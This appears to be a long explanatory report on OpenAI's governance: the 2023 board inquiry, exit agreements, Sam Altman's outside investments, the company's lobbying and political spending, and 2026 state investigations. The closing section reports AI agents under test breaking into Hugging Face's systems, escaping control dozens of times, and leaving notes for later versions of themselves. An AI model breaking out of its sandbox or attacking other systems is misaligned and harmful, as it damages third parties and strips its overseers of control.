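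The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents, according to Fortune (2024). On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that they had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reported that the lawyers found the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat.

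These findings are narrower than an acquittal, because finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal left the directors free to keep or dismiss him. In its summary, OpenAI also reported WilmerHale's conclusion that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The lawyers therefore accepted the directors' stated reason for acting, which was that they distrusted what Altman told them. Taylor confirmed that the dispute was not about product safety, finances or statements to customers, according to OODA Loop (2024). The public never learned whether Altman had misled the board.

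WilmerHale's reasoning is unavailable because the firm never wrote it down. Journalists at the time assumed a report existed, and OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one. Two years later, Farrow and Marantz found that the firm had only briefed Taylor and Summers orally. A person close to the inquiry said this was partly on the advice of the two men's personal lawyers. The public received a summary of about 800 words.

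Six people close to the inquiry told the reporters it seemed designed to limit transparency. Some said the investigators at first failed to contact important figures. One employee they interviewed thought they cared about the events of November and "not the history of his integrity". Others held back because they doubted the investigators would keep them anonymous. By these accounts, WilmerHale spent much of its effort looking for clear criminality, which the old board had never alleged.

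Taylor called the review "thorough and independent" and saw no need for a formal written report, since he and Summers had heard the findings in person. Some of the lawyers involved said they had followed the facts wherever they led. Private companies sometimes avoid written findings because these can create legal liability. But a charity controlled OpenAI, and the charity's future directors needed to know why their predecessors had lost trust in the chief executive. Uber published a thirteen-page summary of its 2017 workplace investigation.

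The lack of a written report has already led to a new dispute about candour. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". If there had been a written report, any board member could have settled the question by checking who had a copy. Some directors told the reporters that doubts about the review might require another investigation.

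Toner and McCauley responded to the announcement by saying that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". According to The Decoder, they later objected that OpenAI had not explained how it reached its decision or shared a report inside or outside the company.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024, a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements provided a test of Altman's candour that did not depend on the word of anyone from the old board. Under the agreements, departing employees risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars, unless they promised never to criticise the company.

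After Vox revealed the terms, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He admitted that its exit papers had contained a provision for doing so, but said he had not known about it and should have. Vox then published further company papers, including the founding documents of a company that held employees' shares. These documents gave OpenAI broad power to cancel the shares or block their sale. Altman had signed them in April 2023, and The Decoder pointed out the contradiction with his claim that he had not known about the clauses.

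OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, and removed that promise from its standard exit papers.

Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but not that he read the clauses. Chief executives sign many long papers their lawyers have prepared, and he may well have skimmed these. If so, his statement was true, but he had failed to notice that his company could threaten its former employees' savings. If he had read the clauses, his statement was false. The documents do not show which happened, and the allegations about GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo leave the same uncertainty.

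OpenAI's employees still complain of being penalised for speaking out. In October 2026 three people it had just dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Their case is about dismissal, not exit terms, and the public evidence does not yet show which account is right.

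### Oversight, coup or misunderstanding

Lehane has insisted that the dismissal was a coup by rogue "effective altruists". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its adherents fear that AI could cause human extinction. The merger talks are the best evidence for this theory, because within about two days of dismissing Altman the directors were discussing whether to hand OpenAI to a rival founded by former OpenAI safety researchers. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy also drew attention to Toner's connections. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, which was also associated with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband.

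But the complaints came from Sutskever and Murati, two of OpenAI's own senior executives, and Sutskever opposed the merger. D'Angelo, who probably asked for the memo, stayed on the board that took Altman back. Ordinary office politics explains more than ideology. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, so Sutskever had a personal grievance as well as a concern about honesty. The directors had reason to check his claims and failed to do so, but his grievance cannot explain what Toner found in the GPT-4 paperwork ten months earlier.

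Altman's preferred explanation is that he dislikes conflict. On a tense call after the dismissal, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him saying, "I can't change my personality." One board member took this to mean that he would keep lying. Altman does not remember the exchange but suggested he might have meant his efforts to unify people. He told Farrow and Marantz that he had been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. Yoon similarly defended Altman as someone who believed his own sales pitches too readily, rather than a Machiavellian villain.

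Parts of Sutskever's memo fit this account well. Sutskever complained that when Amodei demanded control of all research and Brockman's dismissal, Altman neither accepted nor refused. A manager who cannot say no will end up giving people incompatible assurances, and they will feel deceived when they find out. Dislike of conflict explains less convincingly why Altman told the board that a panel had approved features it had not approved, since nobody was asking him to take sides between colleagues. The directors could not rely on what he told them, whether he was calculating or merely eager to please.

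In November 2026 Altman told the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani that former colleagues had become competitors because many people "only trust themselves" to build such a powerful technology, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). He attributed his employees' support in 2023 to their shared mission. Both explanations have some merit, but the first does not address specific complaints about what he said, and the second omits the share sale.

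The evidence best supports the view that the directors had good grounds to act but handled the dismissal badly. They had caught Altman giving at least one wrong answer about safety, had discovered several important matters by accident, and had heard from two senior executives who said he had misled them too. WilmerHale accepted that the dismissal was within the board's discretion. But besides handling the publicity poorly, the directors did not interview the people Sutskever had named or give Altman a chance to answer the accusations, so they dismissed him on evidence that nobody had tested.

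Toner still defends the decision. She told SRF that the directors had concluded they could no longer trust Altman. When the interviewer asked who controls the big AI companies today, she said hardly anyone does. She wants the law to require companies to disclose what they are doing, how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to give independent auditors access to check those disclosures. She did not propose stronger boards as the remedy.

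## Conflict of interest: the private stakes of OpenAI's leaders

Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also worried about his private investments. He had disclosed so little about them that the directors could not tell how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Mint. One example was the startup fund that Toner says he kept from the board. In May 2026, Musk's lawyers showed the court in Oakland what many of his investments were worth.

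### What counts as a conflict

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could influence a decision they make for an organisation. A hospital director who owns a company that sells beds has a conflict when the hospital needs beds, even if the company's beds are the best and cheapest available. Having a conflict is not misconduct. Disclosing it means telling the board about the company before the board decides. Stepping aside, or recusal, means leaving the decision to others. A director who recommends the company and then leaves the room for the vote has stepped aside from only part of the decision.

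Profiting at the hospital's expense is more serious. It means the director gains because the hospital pays too much or buys beds it doesn't need. Critics call this self-dealing, though lawyers also use the word for fair transactions between an organisation and its insiders.

The standard is stricter for charities because they have no owners who, like a company's shareholders, could approve a conflicted deal once they know the facts. American tax law therefore forbids a charity to give insiders more than fair value. An insider who receives too much must return the excess and pay a tax of 25% of it, plus a further 200% if they fail to return it in time. The law presumes a deal was fair if directors without a conflict approved it in advance, compared it with similar deals and recorded their reasons.

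These tax rules apply most directly to the OpenAI Foundation, while OpenAI's business made the deals described below. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the Foundation owns more than a fifth of the company, so a bad contract would cost the charity money too.

### The holdings shown at the trial

On 12 May Musk's lawyer Steven Molo presented a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). His $1.7 billion stake in the fusion company Helion made up about two-thirds of the total. He also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs.

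The list establishes that Altman had conflicts, but not how he handled them. The table covers the four best-known cases, including those involving other OpenAI leaders. It draws on testimony reported by Reuters and GeekWire, Mint's article, and the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is weaker evidence because it comes from a campaign group.

| Company | Dealings with OpenAI | Leaders' interests | Approval and recusal |
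|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | A 2024 agreement on future electricity, and a later right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035 | Altman owns about a third, and Brockman has a stake | Altman says he stepped aside from the decision and the final terms; who approved them is unclear |
| Reddit (social media) | A $200 million data deal in May 2024 | Altman's shares were worth over $600 million when Reddit listed that year; he had sold them by the end of 2025 | Altman took part in the talks and says the board was to approve the final terms |
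| Cerebras (AI chips) | A computing contract worth more than $10 billion | Altman had $3.2 million in shares; Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also hold some | Unclear |
| Sierra (AI for customer service) | An OpenAI "Frontier Partner" | Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, is its chief executive | Unclear |

### Helion

Helion hopes to make electricity by fusing atomic nuclei, as the sun does. According to GeekWire, nobody has yet shown that this can work commercially. Altman chaired Helion's board from 2015 until March 2026 and invested $375 million in the company in 2021.

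In late 2022 Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and he testified that he had vouched for it as a good deal. When the two companies signed an agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". By his own account, then, he stepped aside only after proposing and recommending the partnership. He also testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power, which he had been doing while he chaired Helion, a company that hoped to sell energy.

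In 2026 Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to Mint. Helion's previous valuation was $5.4 billion. If Altman's percentage ownership had stayed about the same, his stake would have risen on paper from $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion. Some employees doubted that Helion's technology would work. Others avoided the Slack channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

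OpenAI refused to invest, which is the best evidence that its safeguards can stop Altman. But it agreed to the 50-gigawatt option, and Helion cited that contract when it sought money from other investors. Thrive, the investment firm that had supported Altman's return in 2023, was set to lead a smaller funding round. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷*, a polemical Chinese article that draws on a later Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the round valued Helion at $15.5 billion and Altman's stake at at least $4.1 billion.

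The evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI's name helped Altman's investment, but not that OpenAI lost by it. Altman testified that the company has never bought any power from Helion. The option also makes reasonable business sense, since OpenAI's data centres need vast amounts of electricity, and Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion from 2028.

Recusal cannot deal with every conflict of this kind. Altman asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, a person familiar with the discussions told the Journal. SoftBank had an obvious reason to please Altman, but OpenAI had no decision to make about Helion's fundraising from which he could recuse himself.

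### Reddit, Cerebras and Sierra

Altman called his part in the Reddit deal "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", but he helped to negotiate the deal. He said that it came out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board wanted him there because he knew the background best, and that colleagues were in the room with him. If the directors knew about his shares and approved the terms independently, this was an acceptable way to manage the conflict, but it was disclosure and outside approval rather than recusal.

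The Cerebras contract is much larger, but Altman had far less at stake. OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing power, which the industry often measures by the electricity it uses, over three years, according to The American Bazaar. The *Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion, twice the figure in the news reports, without explaining the difference. Altman's $3.2 million stake was about a thousandth of his holdings on Molo's list. Even if it has since grown more than sixfold, as 新智元 reports, it is a weak motive for someone with billions in other holdings.

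D'Angelo's shares may matter more because he is an outside director, whose job is to check the managers' decisions. The *Report Card* does not give the value of his stake or report whether he, Altman or Brockman stepped aside.

Taylor's position at Sierra creates a conflict whenever OpenAI sets terms for its partners. The *Report Card* describes neither the terms of the partnership nor the size of his stake, so it gives no basis for concluding that he profited at OpenAI's expense. The conflict is still awkward because Taylor chairs the board that has to police everyone else's conflicts. After Altman's return, the new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers. The board has never disclosed the details of that policy or the committee's findings, according to Mint and Wieder in *Oversight chair seeks information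 from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*.

Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies. Taylor joined the board only after the directors who dismissed Altman had complained, so his testimony does not contradict them. Altman may have disclosed more to the second board than to the first.

Altman's ties to two other companies raised similar questions. In summer 2025 he proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office holds shares, but the talks lapsed. In January 2026 OpenAI announced an investment in Merge Labs, which develops links between brains and computers. Altman co-founded Merge and sits on its board, but his spokesperson told the Journal that he owns none of it. If so, he has no money at stake, though he still owes loyalty to both companies.

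### "No equity"

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing on AI that he had no equity in OpenAI, and added, "I'm doing this because I love it." He held no shares directly, but he had a small indirect interest through an old investment by Y Combinator, the incubator he used to run. In a Vanity Fair interview he called it "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure," according to Dina (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*.

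That stake was probably too small to have affected his decisions. His failure to mention Helion was more important. By the time of the hearing, he had already asked OpenAI's board to consider working with Helion, in which he had invested $375 million. Senators who heard that he had no equity could easily have concluded, wrongly, that he had no financial interest in OpenAI's decisions.

Altman now regrets not taking shares. He told Vanity Fair that having none had become a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about money that way. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in November 2026, Brockman recalled urging him to accept equity when they were setting up the company. "I should have listened to Greg," Altman replied, according to NDTV Profit.

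Brockman did take equity, and his shares were worth nearly $30 billion by the time of the trial. They gave him a direct interest in OpenAI's commercial success, the subject of some of the most awkward lines in his diary. He also has a financial tie to Altman. Musk's lawyers read out an email from Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, relaying what Altman had told him. Birchall wrote that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side" with a percentage of Altman's family office, and that this might make Brockman feel "greater allegiance" to Altman. When a lawyer asked Brockman whether he was loyal to Altman, he answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

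Birchall worked for Musk and was reporting a conversation, so his view of the motive deserves caution. But the arrangement matters because Brockman chaired the nonprofit's board until November 2023, and a chairman who shares in the chief executive's private investments is poorly placed to supervise him.

### Whether shares would give Altman better incentives

Ten Republican state attorneys general argue that because Altman has no direct equity, his interests have "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. If OpenAI overpays a supplier that Altman partly owns, he gains through his stake in the supplier and loses almost nothing from the harm to OpenAI.

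They are right about the incentive, but owning OpenAI shares would have done little to change it. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, Brockman's holding was about 3.5% of the company. If OpenAI had invested $500 million in Helion and lost it all, an owner of 3.5% would have lost less than $20 million. Altman's Helion stake would have gained more than $8 billion on paper. Even with as many OpenAI shares as Brockman, he would have had a strong financial reason to want the deal. Altman can also benefit from such paper gains without selling, because he borrows from JPMorgan against his startup shares to invest in other companies.

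Owning shares would also create a conflict with OpenAI's mission. For Brockman, each 1% rise in the company's value is worth about $300 million, which gives him a personal reason to prefer a profitable release to a cautious delay. Altman has no equity, so he has much less personal reason to put OpenAI's profits ahead of safety. But his lack of equity does not reduce his conflicts of interest when OpenAI chooses suppliers and partners.

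The claim that Altman turned down equity because he planned to profit through suppliers is harder to support. He first invested in Helion in 2015, years before OpenAI had a commercial arm, and built much of his portfolio while running Y Combinator. He told Vanity Fair that there was nothing more he wanted to buy, and that power "would be closer to true" as his reason for doing the job.

Boards of public companies typically pay top executives in shares and bar them from taking significant stakes in outside ventures. OpenAI has done neither with Altman. For a company controlled by a charity, barring such stakes is more useful than paying in shares, because it removes conflicts of interest with suppliers without giving the chief executive a larger stake in profits.

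### The inquiries in Washington

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman asking for a briefing on the audit committee and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, both by 22 May. The House committee wanted to make sure that donations to charities were not used to inflate the value of companies in which executives had a stake.

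Comer raises a legitimate question in his letter, but some of his claims are loose. He presents the directors' ignorance of Altman's investments as the reason they removed him, whereas the Journal described it as one contributing factor. His reference to donations also fits poorly, since the $500 million proposed for Helion was several times what donors had given OpenAI in its early years and would have come from the business.

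Four days later, the ten attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's listing documents closely. Unlike their counterparts in California and Delaware, they do not supervise OpenAI's charity, and they wrote chiefly on behalf of state pension funds. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that these pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares because they invest through pooled funds that would include the company. In a passage quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, the attorneys general accuse Altman of "a history of self-dealing". The trial record establishes the conflicts of interest, but not self-dealing in the sense of a loss to OpenAI.

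Both letters came from Republicans during Musk's trial, and Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration. Musk's critics suspect him and other rivals of trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. But Altman is also an ally of Trump, and his holdings are the same whatever people's motives for citing them.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about either letter, and Taylor's testimony is the closest thing to a public defence. The SEC declined to comment. Neither request appears to have led to a public finding, and in October the *Report Card* mentioned both without reporting an outcome.

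OpenAI's planned stock listing may reveal more about its leaders' private stakes. In an opinion article, Fortune (2026) argued that the SEC must make investors aware of the conflicts in OpenAI's structure. SEC rules already require a company that lists its shares to describe transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, along with its policy for approving them. Those deals are distinct from OpenAI's much larger dealings with corporate investors. 新智元 reports, citing The Information's account of the confidential draft filing, that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to "related parties". That category includes Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing power, so the percentage does not show how much Altman's companies received.

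## Regulation: OpenAI's lobbying and the investigations of it

Laws and regulators are external checks on OpenAI, alongside the internal checks of its board and conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI has tried to influence laws and regulators since at least 2022, and since July 2026 it has also faced state and federal investigations into its safety failures.

Critics often accuse OpenAI of asking for regulation in public while fighting it in private. That accusation mixes up several kinds of conduct. A company can support regulation in general. It can support or oppose a particular bill, such as one that requires inspections. It can also seek rules that favour itself, such as a licence fee that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. People call this regulatory capture, a term that also describes regulators who come to serve the industry they are supposed to control.

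A company's conduct over particular bills is better evidence of what it wants than its support for regulation in general, because general support doesn't commit it to anything. However, a company that supports regulation in general may sincerely think a particular bill is bad.

### The Senate and the European Union

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He also suggested requiring tests for the most capable models, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

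Altman's testimony shows only general support for licensing, because he was describing an idea rather than backing a bill. A licence could also have protected OpenAI. The company already had the leading chatbot and could easily have paid for the paperwork, while later competitors would have needed the government's permission to catch up. However, Altman wanted the licence to apply only above a threshold of capability, which would have spared most small companies and covered OpenAI first.

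Two years later, on 8 May 2025, he told senators that the country needed to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. The later hearing was about competition with China, which explains some of the change in emphasis.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe began before Altman's Senate testimony. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed that the company had sought to weaken the European Union's AI Act, which places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI. Legislators were considering whether to treat all general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, as high-risk. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper stating that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Like Microsoft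 and Google, OpenAI wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that use a model for high-risk purposes, not on those that build it.

OpenAI's lobbying largely succeeded. The draft that EU legislators approved in 2023 did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. It placed more limited duties on makers of "foundation models", a category that OpenAI had encouraged, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights read the white paper and concluded OpenAI "got what they asked for", International Business Times reported. She thought technology companies were using talk of public benefit to hide a financial interest.

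OpenAI was lobbying to reduce its own obligations under a particular bill. This would have moved costs from a few large developers to their many customers, but it was not capture in the sense of burdening competitors. OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and only the second use puts anyone's livelihood at risk. But eight months later Altman told senators that models above a certain capability needed a licence regardless of their use. The two positions are consistent only if GPT-3 fell below his threshold, which it may well have done.

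### California's first bill

In 2024 OpenAI increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold and hired its first lobbyists to oppose AI bills in the California legislature, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). The main bill that year was state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to test some large models for safety before releasing them.

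OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a 21 August letter to Wiener, signed by Jason Kwon, by then its chief strategy officer. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and federal agencies have the experts to assess them. He warned that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff and create "a patchwork of state laws". He also predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

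Wiener replied that Congress had not acted and that he doubted it would. Leaving California would not exempt a company, because the bill covered anyone doing business in the state. He described the bill as asking large AI labs "to do what they've already committed to doing", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

Kwon's letter is mainly about who should regulate AI, and it says little against the safety tests themselves. This is consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency in his testimony. But none of the federal measures Kwon praised would have created one. They were an executive order that he said included voluntary commitments, a bill to support the government's AI Safety Institute, and two bills on research resources and education. When OpenAI opposed the binding state rule, the binding federal rule it favoured did not exist.

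Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason. He said a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### California's second bill

In 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. It requires them to publish their safety policies, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Companies that break it face civil penalties.

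While legislators were considering SB 53, Chris Lehane, who had advised Altman during his dismissal and was OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom. In his letter of 11 August, Lehane (2025) did not mention the bill by name. He asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's code of practice for AI, or make a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the previous week that it would sign the EU code, and it had already agreed to let a federal centre evaluate its models, so it would have met California's requirements by keeping its existing commitments.

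Lehane argued that duplicate rules waste effort, that a state cannot carry out tests that require secret information, and that Chinese companies would gain if American ones had to follow inconsistent rules. The first two are good arguments for sharing test results, but they do not justify treating a signature as compliance. A company can sign a code and then break it, and California would have had little left to enforce. Lehane also wrote that "OpenAI is a non-profit", although a commercial company had done most of its work since 2019.

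OpenAI was trying to reduce its own duties with the proposal, but it had little to do with regulatory capture. Lehane asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could bear more easily. A company trying to shut out newcomers would want those rules to apply to smaller developers too. In a post published with the letter, OpenAI (2025) objected that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

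OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it that September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is harsher, saying that the company had lobbied against the bill.

### The subpoenas to critics

During the same months, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena nonprofit groups that had criticised its restructuring. A subpoena is a legally binding demand for evidence, which each side in an American civil lawsuit can send to people outside the case. The groups included the Midas Project, which had helped compile *The OpenAI Files*, and Encode, which campaigned for SB 53.

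In October 2025, after Newsom had signed the bill, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered OpenAI's subpoena to his home at dinner time. OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that OpenAI had asked his group to list every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee it had spoken to about the restructuring.

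Kwon answered publicly that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded them.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, since he was suing the company while running a competitor, and his associates had circulated damaging material about Altman. But it could have settled the question by asking each group for its funding records and its correspondence with Musk. Calvin's messages to legislators about a transparency bill would have revealed little about that money. They would mostly have shown how the campaign for the bill, which OpenAI had not supported, was run. Whatever the intention, demands like these can frighten small organisations, which have to pay lawyers to resist them.

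Calvin said that Encode objected in writing and OpenAI never replied, so no court ruled on his subpoena. He also said that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's broader conduct in gathering evidence for the case. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

### Leading the Future

Brockman has tried to influence which legislators are elected. In August 2025 he and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds a stake in OpenAI, backed Leading the Future, a new super PAC that started with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates.

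Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025. They gave the same amounts to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo, bringing their total to $50 million. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave Leading the Future $50 million.

Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties who want a single national approach to AI regulation. It borrowed its method from the cryptocurrency industry, running advertisements about subjects such as the economy and immigration that may not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its first major target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. A committee funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against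 him, and he lost (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*).

On 1 June, OpenAI (2026) tried to distance itself from Leading the Future in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. It said that it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, that the Brockmans' gifts were personal, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also said that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations.

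The statement came after OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the group at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The statement left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. People in AI policy circles also think he chose one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated nonprofit Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work and that "the corporate funders all have a say".

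OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money. Federal records support the denial for the super PAC, since they list the Brockmans as donors rather than OpenAI. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI gave to it. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. If so, he was wrong about the source of the money, but his remark still shows that someone running part of the operation thought of OpenAI as a backer with influence.

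OpenAI's statement is therefore probably accurate about money and incomplete about Lehane. Its distinction between the company and its president also matters little in practice, because Brockman's fortune consists largely of OpenAI shares, and a law that delayed the company's products could cost him far more than he donated. Anthropic gave at least $40 million of company money to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports stricter oversight. Anthropic has commercial interests too, but the public can see that it is responsible for the donation.

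Leading the Future, which Brockman funds, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races in October 2026, while OpenAI's leaders were asking for federal safety rules (Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026)). Brockman has said that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", but Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against the group, told Reuters that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation".

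The Brockmans backed out of giving a further $25 million in September, and Greg Brockman called the group a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). In the November elections, dozens of the group's candidates won, but most of those in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarises reporting by WIRED.

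### OpenAI under investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require it to report this. As KQED explains, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Legislators had softened the bill to overcome the industry's objections.

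The first official response came from 15 state attorneys general, all Republicans, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa. They wrote to Altman on 3 August that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of documents, including any notes its agents had left for later versions of themselves. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks.

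The last demand might have made people less safe if OpenAI had obeyed it for long, because a developer needs such tests to learn how dangerous a model is before releasing it. The attorneys general partly allowed for this by asking OpenAI to stop the tests only until it could show it could run them in a controlled way.

California had more power over OpenAI because of its 2025 agreement with the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the safety conditions, opened an investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice's *As Part of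 Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His complaint states that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. In one incident, on 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped after OpenAI had tightened its security, and the training run continued for another two hours (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked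 Hugging Face*). No court has tested these allegations, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. News reports of the suit do not mention a claim that OpenAI breached the 2025 agreement. He may have thought the other claims would be easier to prove, because he can base them on what the agents did, whereas much of the agreement depends on what directors considered when making decisions. But the defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the charity whose committee is supposed to oversee the company's safety.

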